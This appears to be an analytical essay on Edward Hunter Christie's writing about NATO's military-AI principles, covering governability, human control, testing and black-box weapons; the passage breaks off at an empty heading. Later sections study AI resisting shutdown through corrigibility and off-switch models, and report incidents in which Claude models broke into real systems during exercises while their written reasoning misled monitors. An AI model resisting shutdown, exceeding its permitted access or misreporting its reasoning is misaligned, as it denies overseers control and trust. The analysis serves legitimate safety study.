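# Edward Hunter Christie on governability and reliability in military AI

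## Christie's role at NATO and the six principles

Edward Hunter Christie is an economist and former official of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, who helped draft the alliance's first policies on artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2021 the NATO governments adopted six Principles of Responsible Use, commitments on how they will develop and use AI for military purposes. Christie helped prepare the principles and has written about their subject before and since, sometimes as an official, sometimes alone and sometimes with co-authors. Armed forces want AI because it is fast and, at a growing number of narrow tasks, better than people. His writings address how they can use it when they must also keep their use of force lawful, keep a person answerable for it, and be able to stop a machine that goes wrong.

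Christie came to AI from economics. After researching trade and energy security in Vienna and working for a European railway association for four years, Christie joined NATO in 2014 as its defence economist, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, and later became deputy head of its Innovation Unit, a staff team created in 2019 to speed up the adoption of new technology. In that post, Christie was lead author of two internal white papers in 2020, one on AI and one on autonomous systems. Christie left the staff that year but returned as a consultant, and Aspen Institute Central Europe (2021) names Christie as lead consultant for NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which contains the six principles. Christie then held research posts at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and, from 2022, at the Finnish Institute in Helsinki. The Helsinki post has since ended, and the College of Europe now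 lists Christie as managing director for North-West Europe at the Economic Security Forum, editor-in-chief of the Journal of Geoeconomics and adjunct professor of defence economics at Sciences Po in Paris. It also lists an earlier job as political affairs director of Hypersonica, a European defence and aerospace company.

### The published writings

Because the white papers were internal, outsiders have to reconstruct Christie's reasoning from published texts, which differ in standing. Two appeared in the alliance's own magazine, NATO Review. Christie wrote the first, *Artificial Intelligence at NATO: dynamic adoption, responsible use*, as deputy head of the Innovation Unit. Published in November 2020, eleven months before the governments agreed on a strategy, it is an official's account of policy still being made. Christie wrote the second, *An Artificial Intelligence Strategy for NATO*,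 with Zoe Stanley-Lockman. NATO's library guide dates it to 25 October 2021, four days after ministers approved the strategy it explains.

Christie wrote three further texts alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Western Defence Policy* (2021), a short note published by the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank, discusses how members of NATO or the European Union can make the most of AI in defence. A longer chapter followed in March 2021 in *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, a conference volume edited by Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro. NATO published the volume, and Christie's byline still gave NATO as an affiliation, but a notice at the front attributes all opinions to the contributors. In *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence*, an article in the journal European View, Christie (2022) argued for more European investment and closer cooperation with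 the United States.

Christie also wrote two pieces with academic co-authors. *NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a chapter with Amy Ertan for a Routledge handbook, discusses NATO's role in relation to the adoption of AI and the demand for principles of responsible state behaviour. A 2023 article in the journal AI and Ethics, with Ertan, Adomaitis and Klaus, is about autonomous weapons.

Writing alone, Christie has mostly been concerned with getting AI into use. The 2021 chapter calls the debate over rules for autonomous weapons "entirely valid" but expressly sets it aside to discuss software development, recruitment, data and relations with technology companies. The 2022 article gives the Principles of Responsible Use one paragraph. The 2020 article, written in NATO's voice, and the 2023 article, written jointly, cover safeguards more fully, which makes it harder to tell what Christie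 personally thinks about them.

### The six principles and their American model

The direct model for NATO's list was American. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles, on the advice of its Defense Innovation Board: its AI had to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. When Christie's official article appeared that November, NATO had no list of its own. Christie could only point to commitments that some member governments had already made, and to work at the United Nations, as a baseline for further talks. Christie had some contact with the American debate too. In a note to the 2022 article, Christie mentions having served in 2020 as the Innovation Unit's liaison with the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that the US Congress had set up to advise on AI policy. (The commission was not the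 source of the five principles.)

NATO's defence ministers agreed on the strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). In its public summary, NATO traces the principles to "Allied approaches" and to work in international forums, without singling out any country, but they closely resemble the American list.

| NATO principle, 2021 | The commitment in brief | US counterpart, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI complies with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply | No separate heading |
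| Responsibility and accountability | People use judgement and care, and a human being answers for the result | Responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | People can understand and review a system to an appropriate degree | Traceable |
| Reliability | A system has defined uses and passes tests within them | Reliable |
| Governability | People can oversee a system, detect unintended behaviour and shut it down | Governable |
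| Bias mitigation | Developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data | Equitable |

The NATO governments made lawfulness a separate principle and added explainability to traceability. A system is traceable if someone can link its outputs to particular inputs. It is explainable if someone can also explain in words why the input led to the output. Many of the most capable AI systems are black boxes, meaning that users can observe their outputs but cannot explain the reasons for them. The NATO governments promised only that their AI will be "appropriately understandable".

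The word "appropriate" also qualifies the level of human judgement that AI requires and the kind of interaction between people and machines, but the public summary does not define it in any of these places. This leaves much of the interpretation to each government, which fits the principles' status as political commitments. They create no treaty obligation, and the summary sets out no penalty for members that ignore them. NATO could hardly have legislated in any case, because, as Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defence College observed in the volume by Lucarelli and colleagues, it is not a legislative body whose directives its members automatically implement, and national governments take most decisions on defence.

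NATO also stated that the principles do not affect or replace existing national and international obligations. A government that fields a badly tested AI system has therefore broken a commitment to its allies, but it may not have broken any law. Deliberately hitting civilians in an AI-guided attack would violate the law of armed conflict even if NATO had never adopted the principles. Of the six, only lawfulness refers directly to rules that are binding independently of the principles.

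NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, where member governments work on putting the principles into practice, and it restated all six when it revised the strategy in July 2024. NATO (2026) still includes adherence to principles of responsible use among the priorities in its January 2026 digital strategy.

### Autonomous weapons, the law and the loop

The principles cover every military use of AI, including personnel software, but most of the public debate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. An automated weapon follows narrow steps its programmers set in advance, whereas an autonomous one adapts to its surroundings and determines on its own how to reach its goal.

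International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, mainly governs such weapons. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both duties call for judgement, and the law addresses them to people. A commander can be asked why an attack seemed reasonable, but a machine cannot be put on trial, so much of the discussion concerns what a person must still do when a machine picks the target.

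States have discussed the matter since 2014 in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under the first, IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS. Under the second, humans must remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In its policy on autonomy, NATO commits to align with these guiding principles and to apply its own six alongside them.

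Specialists describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. Suppose a ship has a gun for shooting down incoming missiles. With a person in the loop, the gun's software picks out a missile and waits for an operator to approve the shot. With a person on the loop, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. If the operator has no part in the process, the person is off the loop. A weapon that needs approval for every attack is not a LAWS under the definition above, since it cannot attack without human intervention, so the hard cases are weapons with a person on or off the loop. For those cases, many governments and scholars want "meaningful human control", meaning enough human involvement to keep the use of force lawful and a person accountable for it.

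### Three classes of military AI

A weapon is an extreme case, and Christie's official 2020 article places it on a broader scale, taken from a 2019 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on the US Defense Department's readiness for AI. At one end is enterprise AI, which helps run the institution, for instance by managing finances or personnel. Next is mission support AI, which has uses such as logistics, maintenance and intelligence work. At the other end is operational AI, which is used in the mission itself. Christie's examples are the software that controls a stationary system or an unmanned vehicle.

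Along this scale the user has less control over the surroundings, and an error does more harm. As Christie explained in NATO Review, machine learning finds statistical patterns in data, and it performs very well when the data are plentiful and accurate but poorly when they are not. A payroll program processes similar records every month. An unmanned vehicle in combat meets unfamiliar terrain, bad weather and an enemy who is trying to mislead it, so its past data are a worse guide and errors are more likely. A clerk also has time to notice and reverse a payroll error, whereas nobody can reverse a shot. Gilli made the same point about enterprise systems, where failure is easier to predict and less catastrophic.

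The classes overlap more than their labels suggest. Christie put intelligence applications in the middle class, mission support, and Gilli gave target detection as an example of the operational class, but a single image-recognition program might serve both purposes. If an analyst's software labels a bus as a rocket launcher and that label is added to a target list, a mission support error has operational consequences. It seems safer to classify a system by how people will use its output than by the office where it runs.

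Christie suggested that the three classes could help set priorities for both the principles and adoption, because the risks differ. The governments only partly followed this suggestion. In the summary of the 2021 strategy, NATO uses the three labels and promises responsible conduct at each level, but applies the same six principles to all types of AI. It adjusts for risk separately, by committing to risk or impact assessments before it deploys a system.

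### Why adoption and responsibility might support each other

Christie starts from the claim that adopting AI quickly and governing it responsibly support each other. In 2020 he called the two "complementary and synergistic". The claim is not obvious, because a compulsory test or a human approval step looks at first like a delay, which an armed force in a technology race wants to avoid.

Christie uses governability as an example of how a principle guides engineering. If a government promises that people will be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves, engineers have to build in ways to detect the misbehaviour and switch the system off. Testers then check these design requirements during testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the series of checks that a military system passes before and during use. Policymakers can use what the engineers and testers learn to replace a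 general principle with a more detailed one. On this view, the people who write principles and the people who build systems are working on the same problems and make each other's work easier.

In the sole-authored 2021 chapter, Christie gave a further reason to expect the two aims to coincide. Christie predicted that armed forces would keep people supervising machines in combat, mainly because the machines may not cope unaided with the full range of real conditions, and to a lesser extent because of norms that require human control. If that is right, commanders have a self-interested reason to do much of what the principles require.

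Another argument for the principles is that they help the forces of different countries operate together. NATO presents them as an aid to this interoperability, and Christie discussed them under the same heading in 2022. Christie did not explain the connection there, but it is easy to infer. If one country's rules forbid its troops to rely on a system that an ally's troops depend on, the two will have trouble fighting side by side, and such differences are easier to settle before the equipment exists.

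This argument works best for safeguards that also make a system more useful, and less well for those that slow it down. Christie's own chapter describes a possible arms race in which each major power fears that the others will soon make tactical decisions much faster, and human constraints are partly crowded out as a result. Under that pressure, militaries may keep a reliable off switch, because every commander wants one, but drop the requirement that a person approve each shot. Christie's 2020 wording is more careful than the slogan. He saw "a good case" for treating the two kinds of work as complementary because certain essential principles serve both, which does not imply that every safeguard does.

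## Human control and the ability to switch a system off

Governability is the principle most directly about stopping a machine. Under it, NATO governments promise that their AI applications will be "developed and used according to their intended functions". The applications must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". People must also be able to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system behaves in unintended ways.

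The U.S. Department of Defense adopted a similar version twenty months earlier. It commits the department to "design and engineer" AI that fulfils its intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. NATO added human-machine interaction and covered use as well as design, so a force that uses a well-built system for the wrong purpose breaks the commitment. NATO's text is looser in one respect. The American version requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, whereas NATO's lists these as examples of steps, so a government might argue that confining a faulty drone to a smaller area was enough.

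Neither text specifies whether a person or the machine does the switching off. The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the American principles, accepted that people cannot be in the loop all the time and recommended systems that disengage automatically when they start to go off course, according to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*. The final American text mentions neither people nor automation. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, attributed most of the wording changes to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, he said only that "there has to be a way" to switch a system off.

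### From the principle to a working switch

Christie's 2020 article for NATO Review turns governability into design requirements by listing "technical abilities" (detect, avoid, disengage, deactivate), but it does not explain how they fit together. In practice, someone has to define the system's intended function, and something has to detect departures from it. Detection is useless unless it alerts a person or triggers an automatic response, a step the article does not mention. The system then has to disengage or deactivate.

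The developers of a drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles must write down which targets it may attack, where, and for how long, and they can easily leave a gap. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers, which met the specification in a way nobody had intended. A drone that attacks an armoured ambulance may also meet its specification, in which case a monitor that compares its behaviour with the specification will raise no alarm.

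Detection requires a record of what the system is doing and an expectation of what it should do, which is why Christie and his co-authors call traceability the key to governability in their 2023 article. The expectation is hard to state for an autonomous weapon. They note that such a weapon should be able to improvise as a soldier does, sometimes in ways that surprise its commander, so a strange manoeuvre may be a fault or a clever move. The monitor also needs its own source of information. If the drone's image software mistakes a tractor for a tank, a monitor that relies on the same software will register a correct attack on a tank. The enemy can also cause errors through jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys, all of which the first US directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

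Alerting a person helps only if the radio link works and the person has the time, information and authority to act. An automatic response needs no link and is faster, but its designers have to choose how sensitive to make it. If it is too sensitive, it may shut down a ship's missile-defence gun during a real attack, because such attacks look abnormal, and if it is not sensitive enough, it misses errors. An enemy who learns what triggers the response can also set it off deliberately.

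Switching a system off requires a command path that still works when the main software has failed, and a safe state for the machine to enter. A gun is fairly harmless once it stops firing, but an aircraft that shuts down its flight software falls on whatever is below. "Disengage" presumably covers such cases, since a drone can break off an attack and keep flying, but neither NATO nor the Pentagon defines the word in its principle.

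### The military reason for keeping control

Christie expected doubts about the machines, more than norms, to keep people in charge, so armed forces might build in human control and a way to switch systems off even without a principle requiring them. In the 2021 chapter in the volume by Lucarelli and colleagues, Christie granted that full autonomy looks attractive for narrowly defined tactical tasks. But Christie expected actual missions to keep "a degree of complexity and surprise" that called for supervision even at the tactical level, and thought commanders "would not be willing to entrust" certain tasks to machines that might fail.

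This prediction about what commanders will want depends on the machines' shortcomings. Suppose a missile-defence gun stops 98 of every 100 missiles when it fires by itself, but only 95 when an operator must approve each shot, because the operator is sometimes late. A commander who wants the ship to survive will drop the approval step. Only norms would then be a reason to keep it, and Christie ranked norms second. Since machines improve at different rates on different tasks, armed forces would probably remove people from one task at a time, without ever deciding to give up human control in general.

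Part of the argument would hold even if the machines became very good. An enemy looks for the conditions in which they fail, so their past record is weak evidence of how they will perform in the next battle. Commanders also want to stop machines for reasons unrelated to competence, such as a ceasefire. This is a reason to keep a person on the loop, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot.

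Pressure on that approval step is already visible. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable for setting it up.

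### The legal case for a person in or on the loop

In 2023 Christie, Ertan, Adomaitis and Klaus argued for human control on legal grounds. They wrote that current machine learning lacks the understanding of context needed for judgements under international humanitarian law (IHL), and that it often cannot give reasons. They added that no one can guarantee that people will one day be able to simply tell software to "understand IHL" and comply. They concluded that lethal autonomous weapon systems must be designed for meaningful human control, and that a person must be in or on the loop wherever autonomous operation seriously endangers compliance with IHL. Besides lawfulness and accountability, they gave this control a third purpose, taken from earlier literature, of keeping human moral agency involved in the use of force.

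The requirement does not cover every attack. In an example they took from other scholars, a weapon confined to warships on the open sea might need less supervision than one used in a city. They also limited the claim to current and near-term technology, and raised the possibility that a machine with a better record than people at sparing civilians would comply better with the IHL principle of humanity. So their legal case, like Christie's military one, weakens as machines improve. A permanent requirement needs the stronger premise that only people can make the contextual and ethical judgements IHL demands, however capable the machine. They attribute that premise to one school of thought in the literature.

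They conceded that a person in the loop may control very little. The volume of data and the speed of decisions "severely limit human oversight", and operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a sophisticated system too much. An opaque system can also make operators trust it too little. The article connects trust to governability through the phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction", which its drafters meant to include work on trust between AI systems and their operators. NATO's public text does not mention trust, but the article is useful evidence of what the phrase meant because Christie helped prepare the principles. An operator who trusts a machine too much will be slow to switch it off, so governability requires trust that matches how well the machine performs.

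Researchers working with NATO have tried to make human control easier to test. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out six dimensions of it, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- a means of changing the system's behaviour
- time to decide and act
- an adequate understanding of the situation
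- an adequate understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

An operator with two seconds to press a stop button has a means of control but not enough time to use it. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal" control, in which an organisation includes a person to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, but gives that person little or no power over the outcome. A NATO research group turned the dimensions into sample requirements for engineers. One requires the system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation and act, but the group left each project to work out how many seconds that means.

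Boardman and McNeish also accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible. The enemy may jam the link, a missile may arrive too quickly, or there may be more machines than people can watch. People then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting the mission's area, duration and permitted actions and setting the conditions for aborting it. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and rejects the term "loop" altogether, because it suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons, such as artillery shells, do not have. On this view, the judgement that counts is the decision to authorise force before launch. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, can choose its target after launch, so whoever launches it has much more to foresee.

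US policy is compatible with both views. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A Senate committee's draft from the same month would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

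### Deception, surrender and a lost link

The 2023 article tests the principles with a thought experiment about weapons that deceive. The law of war permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and feigned attacks. It forbids perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting that enemy to rely on the law's protection. If a damaged autonomous weapon lies still on a battlefield, then reactivates and shoots soldiers who approach to inspect it, that is perfidy. If the enemy sends a robot instead, the weapon may lawfully destroy it, because the rule against perfidy protects only people. Oddly, a weapon may transmit a false military signal that identifies it as friendly, but it may not carry false physical markings.

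Because so much deception is lawful, Christie and the co-authors expect states to want machines capable of it. Such a machine would need the technical ability to deceive, great accuracy in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, secrecy, and an "exceptionally high degree of trust" between it and its commanders. The article cites chatbots that learned to deceive one another while pursuing their goals, though no one had designed them to. To trust a weapon trained to mislead the enemy, a commander would need evidence that it does not also send misleading reports to its own side.

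Soldiers may surrender to a machine, and the article concludes that a machine must be able to recognise this if it is to fight people lawfully. If it cannot process the surrender by itself, it must at least cease fire, report to its commanders and wait for instructions. This fallback is sensible, but while it removes the need to handle the surrender, the machine must still detect that one may be happening, which could be the harder task in smoke or darkness.

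The fallback also creates a weakness. Under the article's reading of the law, soldiers may pretend to surrender to a machine to destroy it, because perfidy requires a human victim. Anyone on the battlefield could then stop the machine by raising their hands. Designers who want to protect an expensive weapon will be tempted to make it slow to accept surrenders, which would endanger people who are really surrendering.

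Reporting and waiting also require a communications link. The article discusses a weapon that is losing a battle and has lost contact with its commanders. Its designers would probably want it to be able to flee or, if it could not, to destroy its sensitive equipment and data before the enemy captured it. It could not lawfully do so by deliberately exploding while people inspected it.

Once the communications link is lost, a person can no longer switch the machine off, so "deactivate" can only mean that the machine carries out a decision people made before the mission. Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper, proposes that a weapon without communications should generally hold its fire. The only exceptions would be contingencies that commanders had approved in advance, within strict limits of time and place, and the weapon would need a fail-safe such as returning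 to base or deactivating itself.

Shutting down and retreating both have drawbacks. A machine that shuts down in enemy territory can be captured and studied, while one that retreats is still operating without supervision. If weapons always stop when they lose their communications link, an enemy can disable a whole fleet by jamming it, but if they carry on, jamming removes human control. No single setting avoids both problems, so commanders have to choose for each mission. More autonomy is acceptable on a short mission over open sea than on a patrol near a town.

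### Systems with a reason to resist

The failures discussed so far come from accident, poor design or enemy action. AI safety researchers also study the possibility that a capable system might itself prevent people from switching it off. Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. A corrigible system tolerates or assists shutdown and does not deceive its programmers. It tends to repair a broken off switch, or at least report it, and any new systems it creates are also corrigible.

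A system built to maximise a score usually scores more if it keeps running, because it cannot finish its task while switched off. Designers can reward it for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose that finishing a mission earns 10 points, obeying a shutdown order earns 2, and there is an even chance of an order. If the system leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. Suppose it can also interfere with its receiver, which cuts the chance of an order to one in ten but lowers the value of the mission to 9 points. If it interferes, it can expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points, which is more than it gets by leaving the switch alone.

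If shutdown is worth 20 points, the system gains by provoking its operators into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. If shutdown is worth exactly 10 points, the system gains nothing by causing or preventing it, but also has no particular reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues examined several such schemes and found none that met all their conditions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what the human wants, but which is unsure exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Let U be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the expected value of the larger of U and zero. That is never less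 than the expected value of acting at once or switching itself off.

Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of hitting civilians, valued at −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 9, because the human stops the attack if it would hit civilians. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

The robot's reason to wait disappears if the human chooses badly. If the operator in the example approves or refuses at random, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board. A tired operator with too much data and two seconds to decide would choose better than a toddler, but the limits that Christie and the co-authors conceded still weaken the reason to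 wait. In the model, delay also does no harm, though it could be fatal in missile defence, and the human can always reply. If the link is cut, waiting is worth nothing, and a robot that reasoned this way would attack. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model around a message from the human to the robot and finds that the human has no incentive to lie. An enemy who can forge the message does have an incentive to deceive the robot.

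NATO's wording makes sense only if the system does not resist. NATO commits to being able to deactivate a system, as one might a vehicle, but does not require the system to leave that ability intact. This is reasonable for a missile-defence gun. Soares and colleagues note that simple agents are easy to program to shut down, and that problems arise only when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the switch or manipulating the people who control it. The assumption is less safe for general-purpose AI agents. In *ShutdownMod*, recent tests by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), these agents mostly stopped when told to, but none of the seven models complied in every scenario.

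Christie does not draw this link. The 2020 article treats deactivation as an engineering feature, and the 2023 article discusses machine deception as a tactic against the enemy. But the conditions for corrigibility would fit Christie's method of turning principles into design requirements. Engineers could require a weapon to report a damaged receiver, and testers could check whether a weapon trained in deception still reports truthfully to its operators. The condition about new systems also has a military counterpart. In the 2021 chapter, Christie expects machines to work in teams and exchange data, so an order to stop one machine may also have to reach any others to which it has passed its task.

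## Testing, reliability and bias

An off switch helps only once a system has started to go wrong, and the principle of reliability is meant to make such failures rare. NATO governments promise that their AI applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and that they will test each application's safety, security and robustness within those use cases throughout its life cycle, including through NATO or national certification. A drone that has passed its tests for finding armoured vehicles in open country therefore does not yet count as reliable in a city, and its testing must continue after it enters service.

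The public summary does not say how well a system must perform. According to the 2023 article by Christie, Ertan, Adomaitis and Klaus, the drafters understood reliability as the technical ability to perform as intended, which includes high accuracy. They took "security" to include resistance to electronic attacks that make a system malfunction or reveal important technical information. Accuracy and security need different tests, because software that labels 99 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly may still fail whenever an enemy paints a certain pattern on a truck.

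A use case is easy to define for a missile-defence gun but hard for software that advises a government. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) examined AI that helps leaders decide whether to go to war, and compared it with cryptography. People who encrypt a message know what they want, and they can tell that the code has failed if the enemy reads the message and acts on it. Leaders often cannot say in advance what they want from an AI adviser beyond good advice, so testers have no clear requirement to test against. If leaders start a war because of that advice, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise, so testers have no way to count failures.

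A sound component can still fail because of how people use it. Müller and colleagues recall that in 1942 American codebreakers suspected a Japanese attack on Midway and broadcast a false report that the island was short of water. Japanese operators repeated the news using their existing codeword for the target, which confirmed the suspicion. Better training might have prevented this, but testing the code's mathematics would not have. Tests of an AI system likewise have to include the people who will operate it.

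### Agile development and stable requirements

Christie wants armed forces to develop AI using a method that makes the promised testing harder. The 2021 chapter in the volume by Lucarelli and colleagues contrasts two development methods. In waterfall development, the traditional method for major weapons, engineers complete each step before beginning the next. This is slow, but it gives testers "ample time" to check a system against stable requirements. In agile development, engineers start from a general statement of the problem, build something quickly, then repeatedly test and revise it. Users receive products "before they are mature" and get updates later. In the 2020 article for NATO Review, Christie recommended agile development for AI because the software industry regards it as best practice.

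The recommendation fits awkwardly with the reliability principle that NATO adopted a year later, which requires explicit use cases, because agile teams avoid fixing detailed requirements at the start. Agile developers often test more frequently than others. Christie describes "rapid and repeated testing", close contact with users and security work at every stage, which can expose faults that a waterfall project might discover years later. But each test result applies only to the version tested, which an agile team will soon replace. Immature software is also more dangerous in a weapon than in a payroll program, because the people who discover its faults may be the soldiers and civilians nearby.

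Christie left open how far agile methods should extend to physical systems such as major military platforms, and advised NATO and its members to experiment. One compromise would be to keep requirements stable for the functions that authorise and stop fire, and to update the rest often. Image recognition would still be a problem, because it needs frequent updates as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, but a new error in it could kill the wrong people.

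### How many trials are enough

Neither NATO nor Christie quantifies the testing problem, but a simple calculation shows its size. Suppose testers want 95 per cent confidence that a drone misidentifies its target in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 100, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials even to show a rate below 1 in 100.

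The result holds only for the version and conditions tested. A team that releases a new version every two weeks would need 7,774 trials a year to keep renewing the 1-in-100 claim. If only 15 of the 299 trials took place in fog, a drone that fails in 18 per cent of foggy attempts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 15. The trials must also be independent, so 299 flights over the same valley on the same afternoon provide much less evidence than 299 independent trials.

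Testers can save effort by reusing evidence when an update is small, or by using simulations, which Christie called essential in a 2020 article. A computer can run thousands of simulated flights overnight, but only in the conditions its programmers thought to include.

In 2023 Christie and his co-authors concluded that traditional comprehensive testing would miss some of the situations a weapon meets in battle, and that flexible "methodological standards" would be more productive. They did not define the term, which presumably means rules for choosing tests, recording results and responding to failures, in place of a fixed list of tests. They are right that no list can be complete. But a commander also needs to know how often the weapon will hit the wrong vehicle in each important set of conditions, and following a good method shows only that the developers worked carefully.

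A civilian case shows how much the choice of test conditions matters. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic had never tested them in an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no intended solution within its scope. In a similar exercise the company built later, one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. A few trials in the right conditions would probably have exposed the fault, but the company learned which conditions to test only from the incidents.

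### The case for black boxes in weapons

Testing matters more when nobody can explain how a system works. Christie and his co-authors argued that NATO's promise of "appropriately understandable" AI should allow black boxes, even in lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such weapons depend on deep learning, which uses many layers of computation to find patterns. Its results are usually hard to explain. They defended black boxes on grounds of accuracy, secrecy and trust.

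They argued that black boxes are often more accurate than systems that people can understand. In a weapon, a more accurate system may hit an enemy where a less accurate one would hit a civilian. They described the benefits of an explanation as "conceptual and not material", because it helps people understand an error after the event. They added that if both sides have autonomous weapons, the more accurate ones will probably win.

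Their premise that accuracy trades off against explainability does not hold for every task. In a note, they acknowledged research describing this trade-off as a myth, and replied that it is a myth only as a universal claim. That reply is enough to defend some black boxes, but a developer should have to show that no understandable system performs as well on the same task.

Explanations can also be useful in practice before a weapon is deployed. Suppose a program has learned to recognise tanks by the snow around them, because most of its training photographs of tanks came from winter exercises. If the test photographs came from the same exercises, it will score very well. An analysis that highlights which parts of each picture affected the result could reveal the mistake before anyone uses the weapon in a snowy village. Such analyses can also mislead, but testers can use them to decide what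 to try next.

The accuracy argument also depends on testing that the co-authors considered incomplete. They would allow black boxes only with a full set of validation techniques, yet they expected even comprehensive testing to miss some battlefield cases. A black box with the best measured accuracy may therefore be the worse choice in conditions that the tests did not cover.

Many defences against attacks on AI work only while the attacker does not know about them. An explanation of how a weapon reaches its decisions could help an enemy who stole it, so the co-authors suggested that it may be safer not to produce one. But armed forces already keep many dangerous secrets, and they can explain a system to their own engineers without publishing anything. The co-authors replied that spies may steal the information and that an enemy may arrive at a similar design independently. An enemy with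 a similar design, however, can analyse it and would then know more about the weapon's faults than a force that had refused to analyse its own.

The co-authors observed that radiologists and other practitioners rely on systems they cannot explain, and expected people who work with an accurate system to come to trust it. But *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from NATO headquarters, lists "Still a black box" among the main challenges and adds that this affects the trust of decision-makers, operational users and the public. The slide gives no evidence, but it suggests that good results have not been enough to secure trust within the organisation.

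Even if users trust a black box, they may be wrong to, as the co-authors' discussion of automation bias implies. They quoted a statement from the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it seems reasonable to rely on an automated assessment if it has very few false positives and the operational context corroborates it. The second condition matters because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are rocket launchers, a program that finds all 10 but mislabels 1 per cent of the other 990 will raise about 20 alarms, and half of them will be wrong. Much of the reason to trust the assessment therefore comes from the independent check against the operational context.

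### Traceability as a minimum

The defence of black boxes is in tension with the co-authors' view that traceability is the key to governability, since people can control a system only if they can predict what it will do. They even suggested that the appropriate level of understandability may be zero for some algorithms.

Under the definitions Christie and his co-authors used, a weapon can be traceable without being explainable. Even if nobody could explain its decisions, it could still record its sensor data, its software's outputs and its actions. The co-authors could therefore have required traceability alone, but they wrote that both properties should be desirable rather than necessary. A government that accepted a weapon with neither would lose what they considered the basis for controlling it.

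After defending black boxes, they came close to noticing the problem. They conceded that governability "may present a different case", because a weapon might invent deceptive tactics and its commanders would need to know whether these were lawful, but they did not revise their conclusion.

Making traceability compulsory and letting the required level of explanation vary would be more consistent. Recording inputs and outputs need not make a weapon less accurate, although designers would have to protect the record from capture. The record would also help investigators work out who was responsible for a mistake. The Anthropic incidents support this priority because they show that an explanation in words can be false. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers changed the evidence to make clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour barely changed until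 the evidence was unambiguous. The record of the model's actions was a better guide than its written reasoning. Some of the company's newer monitoring tools would have missed the incident because they accepted that reasoning.

### Bias as a problem of data quality

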